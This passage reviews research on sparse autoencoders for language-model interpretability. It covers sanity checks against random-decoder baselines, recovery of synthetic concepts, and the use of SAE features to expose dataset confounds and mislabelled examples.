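If an SAE with random directions did as well on a benchmark as a trained one, a good score would not show that the trained SAE had learned the model's concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly on Gemma-2-2B. It compared normally trained SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions were fixed at random values, and with SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

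| Test | Normal training | Decoder near random start | Decoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 | – |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 |

These figures come from SAEs of different types and sparsity levels, so small differences between columns mean little. In the detection test, for example, normal training also scored 0.70 at the sparsity used for the fixed decoder.

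Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks can't establish whether an SAE has learned meaningful features. Their conclusion is most convincing for detection, because with 73,728 features to choose from, one will often correlate with the concept even if its decoder direction is random.

The near-ties in the other tests are less surprising than they look, because training can change a direction substantially while keeping it close to its starting point. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction orthogonal to that point. That is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

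The last test is the most relevant to entanglement. It copies selected feature values from one city to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The fixed random decoder improved on that by between a third and a half as much as normal training did. The learned directions therefore seem to help with selective editing, although the test does not cover steering in open-ended text.

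Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore do well on a reconstruction test and still lack a feature for a rare behaviour.

Better measures may distinguish trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations on the image model CLIP, using images with labelled concepts. Two measures hardly distinguished them and another scored the untrained SAE higher, but scores on measures that matched features to the labelled concepts were clearly lower without training.

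### Finding a confound nobody had named

Because an SAE learns from unlabelled activations, it can suggest a confound that the researcher hadn't thought of. While preparing their data on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. The team was not sure it would have noticed this using only linear probes, unless it had read the data by hand.

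They removed this and other formatting differences before training any probes, so the near-perfect linear probe also benefited from the SAE. It might otherwise have learned to detect question marks.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems in their own datasets. In a task to distinguish AI-written from human-written text, a feature for full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The AI texts were more likely to end with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. A feature for strings of numbers distinguished Obama-era headlines from others with an AUROC of 0.78.

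An ordinary probe can also lead to such discoveries. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran a probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation, which revealed the same confound. However, the probe gives a single list of examples that may mix several causes, whereas an SAE gives separate candidates that the researcher can inspect one by one, often with descriptions already available. These descriptions can be wrong, so the researcher still has to check each candidate against the data.

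SAEs may also help find errors in labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature's predictions often differed from the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority judgement differed from the original label in 25% of cases. On these sentences, the single feature matched the new judgements much better than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. Over the whole test set, the two were about equally accurate, and the ordinary probe also flagged many of the mislabelled sentences.

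The SAE used for this kind of search can come from a different model than the one the researcher wants to steer or monitor. Smith and colleagues point out that the confound is in the texts, so a researcher can find it using a small open model with a published SAE, correct the dataset, and then compute a difference in means or train a probe on a larger model that has no SAE.
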